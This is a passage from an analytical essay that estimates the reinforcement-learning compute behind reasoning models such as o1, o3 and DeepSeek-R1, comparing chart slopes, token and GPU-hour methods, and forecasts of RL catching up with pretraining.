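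The lack of units makes it hard to compare results between laboratories. Epoch AI observed that R1-Zero's accuracy rises roughly log-linearly with training steps, much as o1's does with compute. The curves have similar shapes, but a slope measured on DeepSeek's axis can't be compared directly with one measured on OpenAI's. The axis of Meta's Muse Spark chart has the same defect.

OpenAI labelled the axis as compute, so it should already account for answers getting longer during training. If OpenAI had used training steps as a stand-in for compute, the true slope would be lower than the charted slope, perhaps by half.

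### The slopes on OpenAI's charts

The table below lists the slopes Ord read from three plots. The last two columns follow from the slope b, because a gain of G points takes G / b decades of compute, or a factor of 10^(G / b).

| Plot | Score, as Ord reads it | Decades | Slope per decade | Compute for 10 more points | Compute to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, test-time compute | 20% to 80% | 2 | 30 | 2.2 times | 100 times |
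| o1, training compute | 33% to 66% | 2 | 16.5 | 4.0 times | 4,300 times |
| o3 launch chart | 26% to 88% | 4 | 15.5 | 4.4 times | 7,400 times |

Ord concludes that RL compute must grow 10,000 times to take a model from 20% to 80%. He describes the slope of o1's training panel as almost exactly half that of the test-time panel. Exactly half would be 15 points per decade (a tenfold increase in compute), so 60 points would take four decades. But he reads the panel as a gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase, and at that rate the required increase is about 4,300 times. His figure rounds 3.6 decades up to 4, a small change in decades that more than doubles the compute. He calls the 10,000 figure a rule of thumb, and his argument that RL training brings poor returns relies mainly on the number of decades.

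The two o1 slopes also don't show whether training or test-time compute is the cheaper way to gain ten points. Each further tenfold increase in training compute costs nine times what the laboratory has spent so far, and the training panel doesn't show that amount. The developer also pays for training once but for test-time compute on every question.

A slope can also give a rough estimate of how much compute separates other models. OpenAI lists 44.6% on the 2024 AIME for o1-preview and 74.4% for o1. At 16.5 points per decade, the 29.8-point gap corresponds to 1.8 decades, so o1 would have had about 64 times the RL compute of o1-preview. The direction is right, since *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* attributes o1's lead over o1-preview on a software benchmark to additional RL compute. The factor of 64 is much less certain. It assumes that the two models lie on the same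 line, with the same base model, training method and answering budget, and OpenAI has confirmed none of this.

### What does the o3 axis measure?

The slope of 15.5 describes RL only if the o3 chart's horizontal axis measures RL compute, as Epoch AI inferred from the high score of the earliest version of o1. There are two ways the axis could show total compute instead, and outsiders can test each with other published figures.

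In the first reading, every dot includes a complete pretraining run. The leftmost dot then represents at least one such run, and o3, four orders of magnitude to its right, represents at least 10,000. Ord puts pretraining for models of this generation at around 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make o3's total 10²⁹. Epoch AI placed the largest training runs of the time at somewhat more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so this reading is too high by a factor of several hundred. The fixed pretraining compute would also bend the line, as in the table above, but Ord's readings of the chart follow a steady slope.

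The second possibility is that OpenAI stopped pretraining early for the smaller dots. If o3's total were 10²⁶ FLOP, the leftmost version of o1 would have had a total of 10²², about a sixtieth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. Yet it would have scored 25% on AIME, while GPT-4o, which had finished pretraining, scored 12% according to the text of OpenAI's o1 post and 9.3% according to the table at the end. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with very incomplete pretraining, and it's hard to see why anyone would do that.

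OpenAI's wording mostly supports Epoch AI's reading of the axis as RL compute. The o1 post explains train-time compute as "more reinforcement learning", and the programming paper calls it RL compute. The o3 post says the extra order of magnitude retraces the scaling path of pretraining, "this time in RL". Only VentureBeat's account points the other way. It reported that OpenAI researchers spoke at the launch of over ten times the training compute of previous versions, with no mention of RL. This may be the reporter's shorthand or the researchers' own. Either way, it doesn't resolve the problem with a total-compute axis, which is the chart's span of four orders of magnitude rather than the final tenfold step.

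The same reasoning limits what else OpenAI could have counted. Any fixed amount of compute included in every dot must be smaller than the leftmost dot's value, so it can be no more than a ten-thousandth of o3's figure. If OpenAI trained its models on worked examples of reasoning before RL began, that stage either used very little compute by comparison or was left out of the count.

An axis without units doesn't show whether the chart leaves out computation that grows in proportion to the plotted amount, or whether the figures were adjusted for better methods. If OpenAI plotted effective compute, which counts efficiency gains as extra compute, and its methods had become three times as efficient between o1 and o3, the tenfold step would represent only 3.3 times as much actual computation.

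### How precise are the slopes?

Ord's readings are approximate, and a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the compute multiple calculated from it. Suppose he misread each end of o1's training panel by two points, in opposite directions. The rise could be anywhere from 29 to 37 points, and the slope from 14.5 to 18.5 points per decade. The compute needed to go from 20% to 80% would then range from about 1,800 to 13,700 times. The range for the o3 chart is narrower, about 4,300 to 13,700 times, because the same errors are spread over four decades. An error in the axis length also matters. If o1's training panel covered 2.2 decades instead of 2, its slope would be exactly 15, and Ord's 10,000 would be correct.

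So the charts fit Ord's figure, but they fit half of it equally well.

The exam adds uncertainty too. An AIME paper has 15 problems, so the whole rise from 33% to 66% amounts to five more problems solved per paper. OpenAI refers to the 2024 "exams" in the plural, so it probably averaged over the two papers set that year, or 30 problems. Giving the model many attempts at each problem averages out lucky guesses but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which problems were chosen. In the extreme case, where a model always solves some problems and never solves the others, a score of 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of about nine percentage points as an estimate of its ability on such problems.

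Part of this error cancels when one measures a slope, because every dot is a score on the same problems. A hard exam lowers all the scores together, which changes the intercept a more than the slope b. But if an exam contains several problems that models learn to solve at about the same stage of training, the line will be steeper there than it would be on another year's exam.

The charts may use different AIME exams. Ord describes the o3 chart as using another version of AIME, and OpenAI's launch post for o3 refers to both the 2024 and 2025 exams. Test conditions also affect the scores. OpenAI reports 98.4% for o3 on the 2025 exam when the model could run Python code, and warns against comparing such results with scores obtained without tools. The o3 chart ends at about 88%, so it presumably shows the model working without tools. At the chart's slope, a ten-point difference in score corresponds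 to about two thirds of an order of magnitude in compute.

The near agreement between 16.5 and 15.5 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Ord treats the o3 chart as confirmation of the o1 chart, but three of the o3 chart's four decades also come from o1, possibly from the same training run, so only the last decade is certainly new. A straight line from 26% to 88% passes through 72.5% where o1 ends, close to o1's published 74.4% on the 2024 exam, though the match may be a coincidence if the chart uses a different exam.

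The model also changes in the last decade of compute. On Ord's description, o1's training covers the first three decades and o3's covers the fourth, so the chart doesn't compare the two models at equal RL compute. His Forethought essay had criticised OpenAI's earlier results on the ARC-AGI puzzles for the same lack of overlap. If o3 had a better base model or better training problems, some of its gain came from those. Even a five-point advantage of this kind would reduce the slope due to RL compute to about 14.3 points per decade, and going from 20% to 80% would then take about 16,000 times the compute. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives an example of such a difference. OpenAI tested two versions of o3 for that paper, and the later one had fresher training data as well as more training.

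Finally, the dots may not come from separate training runs. Ord describes the o3 chart as showing the models "during RL training", which suggests that OpenAI measured each run repeatedly. In Kaplan and colleagues' work on pretraining, measurements taken partway through a run made small compute budgets look worse than they were. If the same is true of RL, slopes taken from a single run are too steep. For example, if a finished run with a hundredth of o1's RL compute would have scored 40% instead of 33%, the slope would be 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, and going from 20% to 80% would take about 41,000 times as much compute instead of 4,300 times.

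A single run can also mislead in the other direction, because late in training the model may be repeating problems. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through its training set. The set must therefore have held about 208,000 questions, and every question after roughly step 6,500 was a repeat. A laboratory planning a longer run could collect more problems first, and its line might then stay steep for longer than a reader would expect from a chart of the shorter run.

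## How can outsiders estimate the size of an RL run, and how close do they come?

OpenAI's charts show how much more RL compute o3 used than o1, but not how much either used, so analysts need other information to estimate the size of a run. They can multiply the number of tokens in the rollouts by the compute each token takes, or multiply the chip-hours by the chips' speed. Laboratories rarely publish every input for either calculation, so analysts fill the gaps with assumptions. DeepSeek later published several of the inputs that one analyst had guessed for R1, so readers can now check his estimate.

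### Counting tokens

The token method first works out how much text the model generated during RL:

tokens = steps × problems per step × rollouts per problem × average rollout length

It then converts the tokens into computation:

FLOP = tokens × parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

"Parameters" here means those the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the pretrained model behind R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network. Multiplying by 671 billion would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 18.

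The last factor is usually between 6 and 10. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The update takes another 6, as in pretraining, with 2 for the prediction and 4 for the adjustments. Some methods, including the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, also run an older copy of the model over every rollout to penalise the new version for drifting too far from it, which adds another 2. An analyst who uses the pretraining figure of 6 leaves out the compute used to generate the rollouts.

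Epoch AI applied the method to Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters:

90 steps × 64 problems × 8 rollouts × 10,000 tokens ≈ 460 million tokens

460 million tokens × 14 billion parameters × 6 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The first three numbers come from Microsoft's report. Epoch AI estimated the length of 10,000 tokens by eye from the midpoint of a graph, and did not know whether it was the true average. If the average was 5,000 or 15,000, the total would be about 2 × 10¹⁹ or 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Including generation, at 8 FLOP per parameter, would raise Epoch AI's figure to about 5 × 10¹⁹. None of these changes would affect its conclusion that Phi-4-reasoning's RL stage was tiny, at less than 0.01% of the compute used for pretraining.

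### Counting GPU-hours

The hardware method needs no information about rollouts:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

For the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%:

140,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 0.4% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nvidia developed this one from.

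If the company counted the hours spent both generating rollouts and updating the model, the analyst doesn't have to choose between 6, 8 and 10 FLOP per parameter, but still has to assume a peak speed and a utilisation. Nvidia generated the rollouts in 8-bit format, so an analyst might use the H100's 8-bit peak for all the hours, which would double the estimate to 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Utilisation is harder to guess. Epoch AI assumed 30%, the low end of the usual 30% to 40% range for large training runs, but warned that RL could be different. It is probably lower in RL, because the model has to write each rollout one token at a time, and chips that finish early may have to wait for the longest rollout. In pretraining the text already exists, so a chip can process all the tokens of a passage at once. At 10% utilisation, Nemotron's RL stage would come to 5 × 10²² FLOP, a third of Epoch AI's figure.

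### Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The R1 paper described the training method but did not give the cost of the RL or all the numbers needed to calculate it. Soon afterwards, Ege Erdil tried to work out the cost in Epoch AI's newsletter. Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated its training costs, but Erdil thought this implausible.

He read two inputs from the paper's graphs: about 8,000 training steps and an average rollout length of about 4,000 tokens. For the other two, he borrowed values from DeepSeek's earlier work, which had used 1,024 problems per step and 64 rollouts per problem:

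8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

Erdil used 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but he arrived at the number in an unusual way. V3's attention mechanism, the part of the network that looks back at earlier tokens, saves memory at the price of extra arithmetic. At a length of 4,000 tokens, it takes about as much computation as the parameters do. He therefore counted 4 FLOP for generating each token instead of 2, and added 4 for working out the adjustments. He did not count a second forward pass for the update, or a pass through an older copy of the model. The total was

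2.1 trillion tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so on this estimate the RL for R1-Zero used about 20% as much compute as pretraining.

To convert FLOP to dollars, Erdil needed the chips' utilisation, the share of their peak speed that they achieved. He could calculate it for V3's pretraining because DeepSeek had reported the chip time per trillion tokens, which came to about 2.66 million H800-hours in total. The chips' peak was 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, and they had achieved about 23% of it. If utilisation was the same in RL, 6 × 10²³ FLOP would take roughly 490,000 GPU-hours, or about $1 million at $2 an hour.

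Erdil called the number of problems and rollouts the biggest source of uncertainty in his estimate. He thought it quite plausible that DeepSeek had used 512 problems per step, which would halve the estimate. But R1 also went through a second round of RL, which might have cost as much as the first. Because these two possibilities would change the total in opposite directions, he kept $1 million as his estimate for everything that turned V3 into R1, and thought it was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

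He was more confident about utilisation. RL would have used as many GPU-hours as pretraining only if its utilisation had been around 5%, which he considered unrealistically low. He checked his estimate against DeepSeek's prices. DeepSeek sold V3's output at $1.10 per million tokens, so generating 2 trillion tokens should have cost at most $2.2 million. At a discounted price of $0.30, they would have cost $600,000, which fitted reasonably well with his estimate of $1 million once he allowed for the updates. But this check used the same 2 trillion tokens as the estimate, so it could not reveal a mistake in the token count.

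### What DeepSeek disclosed

Eight months later, in September, Nature published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It gave the missing numbers of steps, problems and rollouts. The supplement added the GPU-hours, which also appear in the appendix of *DeepSeek-R1*.

The table compares Erdil's inputs for R1-Zero with DeepSeek's. The average length, token count and utilisation in the DeepSeek column are approximate because DeepSeek did not state them.

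| Input | Erdil | DeepSeek | Erdil's figure divided by DeepSeek's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.8 |
| Problems per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| Rollouts per problem | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Total rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million | 98 |
| Average rollout length | 4,000 tokens | about 7,000 tokens | 0.6 |
| Total tokens | 2.1 trillion | about 38 billion | 55 |
| Utilisation | 23% | about 2% | 11 |
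| GPU-hours | about 490,000 | 101,000 | 5 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | about $1 million | $202,000 | 5 |

DeepSeek's graph shows an average of about 4,750 tokens per rollout up to step 8,000, so the main uncertainty in the token count is how long rollouts were after that. An average of 15,000 for the last 2,400 steps, a guess that allows for the higher length limit, gives a total of 38 billion tokens. Guesses of 9,000 and 30,000 would give 30 billion and 56 billion. Even if every rollout had run to its length limit, the total would have been 211 billion, a tenth of Erdil's figure.

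Erdil's estimate of the GPU-hours was nevertheless only about five times too high, because he also overestimated the utilisation, which partly cancelled his error in the token count. At his 8 FLOP per parameter, 38 billion tokens come to about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. The chips could have done 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 101,000 hours at full speed, so they achieved about 2% of their peak. His token count was 55 times too high, but he assumed that the chips would process tokens 11 times faster than they did.

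DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero. An analyst who knew the right number of tokens but kept Erdil's figure of 23% utilisation would have estimated only 9,000, which is further from the truth than Erdil's own estimate.

The 2% utilisation figure is rough. If DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 16-bit numbers, the peak speed would be half as high and the utilisation about 4%. Counting the older copy of the model and the second forward pass would raise the figure by about half. Together, these corrections give about 6%, which is still far below 23% and close to the level Erdil dismissed as unrealistic. He was still right that RL cost much less than pretraining, because it processed so few tokens.

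DeepSeek's training schedule suggests why utilisation was so low. The model generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, which DeepSeek split into batches of 512 for 16 successive updates. The 198-hour run therefore had 650 rounds of generation, or one about every 18 minutes. Erdil noted that DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a single rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, during which chips that have finished shorter rollouts may sit idle. DeepSeek evidently knew about the problem, since it describes a technique for shortening the wait for the longest rollouts. Moving models in and out of the chips' memory between generating, scoring and updating also took time.

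Erdil's estimate of the run's length was close. He calculated that generating the rollouts would take seven or eight days at 50 tokens per second, and R1-Zero's run took just over eight. But he thought the arithmetic was in line with what V3's full cluster of 2,048 chips could do in that time, while DeepSeek used only 512. This fourfold error in the number of chips accounts for most of the fivefold gap in GPU-hours.

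The size of R1-Zero's run in FLOP also depends on what one counts. The arithmetic on the tokens comes to roughly 10²² FLOP, or about 0.3% of V3's pretraining. Converting the run's GPU-hours to FLOP at V3's utilisation gives 1.3 × 10²³, or about 4%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 H800-hours and 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Dividing 100,000 by V3's 2.66 million pretraining hours gives almost exactly 3.75%, so the paper seems to have compared GPU-hours rather than FLOP.

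Hours are the better measure of what the run cost DeepSeek, since an idle chip costs as much as a busy one. But comparing one laboratory's hours, converted to compute at an assumed utilisation, with another's token-based figure can be misleading. For R1-Zero, the two methods differ by a factor of about 11. Epoch AI estimated Nemotron's compute from hours and Phi-4-reasoning's from tokens, so the gap between those two models may be smaller than it looks.

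### R1-Zero, R1 and the $294,000

R1-Zero was an experiment, and R1 was the model DeepSeek released for general use. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek did not simply continue training it. It went back to V3's pretrained version and took it through several stages:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of worked examples, many of them rollouts from R1-Zero that people and other models had cleaned up, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on them. Fine-tuning means further training on chosen examples, in the same way as in pretraining.
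2. It then ran RL on reasoning problems, again with 512 rollouts per step.
3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, and fine-tuned V3's pretrained version on the whole set.
4. A final round of RL lasted 1,700 steps and also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek lists 41,000 GPU-hours for R1, calculated from 512 chips running for about 80 hours. It also describes this as about four days, which would be 96 hours and 49,000 GPU-hours. Erdil had allowed that the later RL might have used as much compute as R1-Zero's, but R1's entire training took only about 40% as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's. He was much closer on the fine-tuning data, which he estimated at 6.4 billion tokens, compared with 4.3 billion in DeepSeek's statistics.

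DeepSeek priced all 147,000 hours, including those for R1-Zero and for creating the fine-tuning examples, at $2 each, or $294,000 in total. Erdil's $1 million was also meant to cover all these stages, so his estimate for the total was 3.4 times too high. The fivefold gap applies to R1-Zero, the stage he actually calculated.

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. Erdil calculates $5.3 million for V3 at $2 an hour. Repeating the final runs alone from scratch would therefore cost about 20 times the published amount.

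DeepSeek also left out its trials on a smaller 30-billion-parameter model, which it ran on a different chip, the A100. It did not include salaries or list any hours for failed runs. The cost table also has no line for the separate reward models it trained on 66,000 pairs of answers and 106,000 safety examples. Such omissions can be large. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

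The $2 per GPU-hour is a rental price that DeepSeek assumed. Erdil used the same price, so the gap between his dollar figure and DeepSeek's reflects only a difference in GPU-hours.

### From R1 to o1 and o3

OpenAI has not published GPU-hours for o1's or o3's RL runs, or enough detail about the rollouts to count tokens. Before DeepSeek's disclosure, Epoch AI tried to narrow the possibilities using indirect evidence: R1's estimated compute, the tenfold ratio between o1 and o3, and Dario Amodei's remark that all companies were still spending little on RL.

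R1 seemed a reasonable starting point for estimating o1's RL compute because the two models had similar scores. DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1 on the 2024 AIME and 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. By Erdil's count, DeepSeek gave scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 was ahead on six. Erdil estimated that R1 used 6 × 10²³ FLOP of RL compute. If o1 used the same amount, the tenfold ratio on OpenAI's launch chart would put o3 at 6 × 10²⁴. The same reasoning gives 1.3 × 10²³ for o1 and 1.3 × 10²⁴ for o3 when it starts from DeepSeek's actual hours for R1-Zero, converted to FLOP at V3's utilisation.

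Epoch AI did not claim that o1 and R1 had used equal amounts of compute. It thought o1 was probably the larger model because it cost much more to run, and a larger model uses more compute for the same number of tokens. This evidence is weaker than it looks because outsiders could see only the price, which was $60 per million output tokens for o1 and $2.20 for R1, and Erdil thought most of the difference was probably OpenAI's profit margin. Epoch AI was also unsure which company trained more efficiently, since DeepSeek had fewer chips and more reason to use them efficiently, but OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023.

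The ceiling comes from Amodei's remark in January 2025, shortly after R1's release. He mentioned amounts of $0.1 million and $1 million, and said that companies were working quickly to scale up RL spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. In another passage, which BGR quoted, he judged that producing R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000, which falls between $0.1 million and $1 million, so he had the right scale for R1.

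If the remark is right that nobody was yet spending hundreds of millions of dollars on RL, then OpenAI's models had used less RL compute than that much money would buy. Epoch AI estimated that amount from V3, whose 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP had cost around $6 million. A few hundred million dollars would buy on the order of 100 times as much, or more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that o1, and most likely o3, had used less RL compute than the largest training runs of the time had used in total. It also thought the gap was probably not many orders of magnitude, since it estimated that R1 and Nemotron had both passed 10²³ FLOP.

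The table shows what these assumptions imply. OpenAI's chart fixes the ratio between the two models at ten, so a figure for one determines the figure for the other. The costs use Erdil's conversion for DeepSeek's chips, at $2 per hour and 23% utilisation.

| Assumption | o1's RL compute | o3's RL compute | Cost of o3's RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 equals R1-Zero, from DeepSeek's hours | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $2 million |
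| o1 equals R1-Zero, from Erdil's estimate | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $10 million |
| o3 reaches Epoch AI's ceiling | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | $160 million |

That leaves roughly 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP for o1 and 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ for o3. Each range spans a factor of 100, as wide as the training panel of the o1 chart.

Neither end of the range is a firm limit. The upper end depends on what Amodei believed about his competitors, and Epoch AI presumed he was guessing from Anthropic's own experience. He was also writing three months before OpenAI released o3, so his remark may not cover all of its training. At the upper end, o1 would have needed nearly 80 times as much compute as R1-Zero for a similar AIME score. This is possible for a larger model and a newer method, but it would be a big difference.

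The bottom of the range assumes that o1's RL run used as much compute as R1-Zero's because the two models had similar scores. DeepSeek's disclosure has lowered this estimate to about a fifth of what Epoch AI could have calculated at the time, but it provides no new information about OpenAI. The lower estimate still relies on an assumed utilisation. If OpenAI counts only the arithmetic done on tokens, and o1 did as much of it as R1-Zero, the figure for o1 would be around 10²² FLOP.

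### Why similar scores do not imply similar compute

Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra both have impressive benchmark scores, and Epoch AI considers Nemotron's comparable to R1's and o1's. Yet Epoch estimates that Nemotron used almost 4,000 times as much RL compute as Phi-4-reasoning. Nemotron's greater size explains a factor of 18, and differences in how the two were estimated may explain some of the rest. Even so, a model can clearly score well with very little RL.

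Before RL, Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and Nvidia used solutions written by DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI explains in an article on reasoning models that once a model's answer has proved correct, another model can learn from its chain of steps. The second model doesn't have to find the solution by trial and error, so the compute used to find it is counted in the first developer's total and not in the second's.

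DeepSeek's own results show this effect unusually clearly. RL alone raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues report that the third of R1's three intermediate versions scored 78.1% with no RL of its own. DeepSeek made that version by fine-tuning V3's pretrained version on the 800,000 examples. Two or three passes over the 4.3 billion tokens in those examples take about 2 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a small fraction of the 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for R1-Zero's GPU hours. The final round of RL then raised the score only to 79.8%.

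The third version used no RL compute itself, though one could also count the compute of every earlier model whose rollouts were included in the examples. Someone judging by its score might guess that it had used about as much RL compute as R1-Zero.

R1 itself may have benefited from OpenAI's models. In the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have indirectly picked up knowledge from them. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such text in the last phase of pretraining. Nobody has published a measure of how much these answers helped, but they could have made V3 a better starting point for RL than a model trained without them. Erdil points out that RL works much better on a base model that already solves some problems, because the model earns rewards more often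 at the start.

Most of the evidence suggests that o1 used more RL compute than R1. OpenAI built o1 first, so it could not learn from an earlier reasoning model's published solutions, whereas later developers could learn from o1's successors. Erdil thought OpenAI might have kept o1's chains of reasoning secret because a limited number of them could turn an ordinary pretrained model into a competent reasoner. Epoch AI has also written that DeepSeek came close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of OpenAI's training compute. The lowest row of FLOP figures for o1 and o3 is therefore better treated as a rough minimum than as a best guess, although o1 could still fall below it if OpenAI's method was unusually efficient.

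The same problem affects the comparison between o1 and o3. OpenAI could have fine-tuned o3 on o1's solutions before starting o3's RL, as DeepSeek did when it fine-tuned R1 on R1-Zero's rollouts. If so, part of o3's score came from o1's RL run, and ten times o1's compute would understate the total compute OpenAI used to reach that score.

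## Has RL compute caught up with pretraining compute?

In early 2025, the known RL runs used much less compute than the pretraining runs that preceded them. Nvidia's RL stage for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, for example, used about 0.4% as much compute as pretraining. But OpenAI had raised its RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, argued in May 2025 that growth this fast would soon have to slow. As long as RL uses a tiny part of a company's training compute, the company can expand it tenfold by moving chips from other work. Once RL uses most of the compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, which was growing about fourfold a year at the time.

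If RL kept growing tenfold every three to five months, he expected it to reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026. To check the date, suppose the largest runs use G times as much compute as RL, and RL grows tenfold every m months. RL then gains 1/m decades a month, while the largest runs gain about 0.05, so they meet after

log₁₀(G) / (1/m − 0.05) months

Josh You took R1 as a possible starting point, using Erdil's estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and estimated that the largest runs used somewhat more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That makes G about 167. With tenfold growth every four months, RL catches up after 11 months, in April 2026. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points from the previous section.

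| RL compute in May 2025 | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (o3, if o1 equalled Erdil's R1) | September 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP (R1, Erdil's estimate) | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP (R1-Zero, from its GPU-hours) | March 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
| 10²² FLOP (R1-Zero, from its tokens) | July 2026 | January 2027 | August 2027 |

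The catch-up date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. Replacing Erdil's starting estimate with the figure from DeepSeek's GPU-hours delays that date by only about three months. The growth rate, however, comes from a single jump between two models. If RL compute had instead grown tenfold a year, still more than twice as fast as total compute, it would have needed about five and a half years to catch up from Erdil's figure. Josh You also warned that RL might stall first, because developers could run out of suitable problems.

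His forecast compares RL compute with the compute used in the largest training runs of any kind. Most of the later evidence compares a model's RL compute with its own pretraining compute, which is easier to match when the model is small.

### Equal FLOP, equal GPU-hours or equal dollars?

Whether RL has caught up also depends on whether compute is measured in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars. Denain and Wu (2026) converted FLOP into GPU-hours and then into dollars in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study of AI companies' spending. They assumed a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and fine-tuning, but only 0.05 to 0.20 for RL, because RL spends much of its time generating text. The appendix gives a lower range for RL, 0.01 to 0.10, and the article does not explain the difference.

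The choice of range has a large effect. The table uses the logarithmic midpoint of each range, 23% for pretraining and either 10% or 3% for RL, and assumes both stages use the same chips.

| If RL equals pretraining in | RL utilisation of 10% | RL utilisation of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | RL takes 2.3 times the GPU-hours | RL takes 7.2 times the GPU-hours |
| GPU-hours | RL performs 44% of the FLOP | RL performs 14% of the FLOP |

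Equal GPU-hours mean equal spending on GPUs if the hourly price is the same, but RL has other costs that pretraining mostly avoids. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explain that most RL environments, the software settings in which a model acts and receives feedback, run on servers without GPUs. A single computer-use task can last several hours. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of RL environments at once on one cluster, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). These servers and the specialists whom companies hire to write hard questions add to the cost of RL but not to its GPU-hours.

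As a company expands RL, its RL training will therefore probably match pretraining in dollars first, then in GPU-hours, and last in FLOP. Someone who says only that RL has reached "pretraining scale" could mean any of the three.

### DeepSeek's rising share

DeepSeek has published enough to follow one developer's compute over time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% as many. The post-training figure excludes the separate training of the R1 models from which V3 drew reasoning ability. DeepSeek later disclosed that R1-Zero and R1 together took 147,000 GPU-hours, equal to 5.5% of V3's pretraining.

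The next figure came in December 2025, when DeepSeek wrote in the introduction to *DeepSeek-V3.2* that its post-training budget was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Later in the paper, it applied the same figure to RL alone. Both statements can be true, particularly if RL made up nearly all the post-training, but "more than 10%" is only a lower bound.

It's also unclear which pretraining DeepSeek meant. V3.2 is the same size as V3, and DeepSeek made it by training an updated version of V3 on a further 946 billion tokens. If the comparison is with V3's original pretraining, 10% is about 266,000 GPU-hours, or 2.6 times what R1-Zero used. If it is only with the extra 946 billion tokens, 10% is about 17,000 GPU-hours at V3's training speed, or a sixth of what R1-Zero used. The first reading is much more plausible, since DeepSeek presents the budget as unusually large.

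Even so, this growth is slow compared with the forecast. At tenfold every five months, the slowest rate Josh You considered, R1-Zero's compute would have grown about 160-fold between January and December 2025, to six times V3's entire pretraining compute. DeepSeek would be unlikely to describe an RL budget that large as more than 10%. But DeepSeek had far fewer chips than the leading American companies, so its growth is weak evidence about theirs. DeepSeek named insufficient post-training compute as one reason open models were falling behind closed ones, which suggests it thought the closed developers were spending a larger share, but it gave no figures for them.

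DeepSeek's percentage refers to cost. If V3.2's RL had the lower utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, a 10% share by cost would be about 1% to 4% by FLOP.

The question is harder to answer for V4, released in 2026, because the final model doesn't go through the mixed RL stage used for V3.2. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and programming, and uses RL on each. A single general model then generates its own answers, and the developers adjust it so that its probabilities for each token move closer to those of the relevant specialist. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this step, which DeepSeek calls on-policy distillation, entirely replaced the mixed RL stage.

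V4's training might include a great deal of RL if the specialists are counted, but almost none if only the final model's training is. Distillation also requires the model to generate rollouts, so its compute resembles RL's even though it uses no reward. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* gives no percentage to compare with V3.2's. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's. DeepSeek would have had to triple its RL compute to keep RL's share the same.

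### The claims from xAI and Cursor

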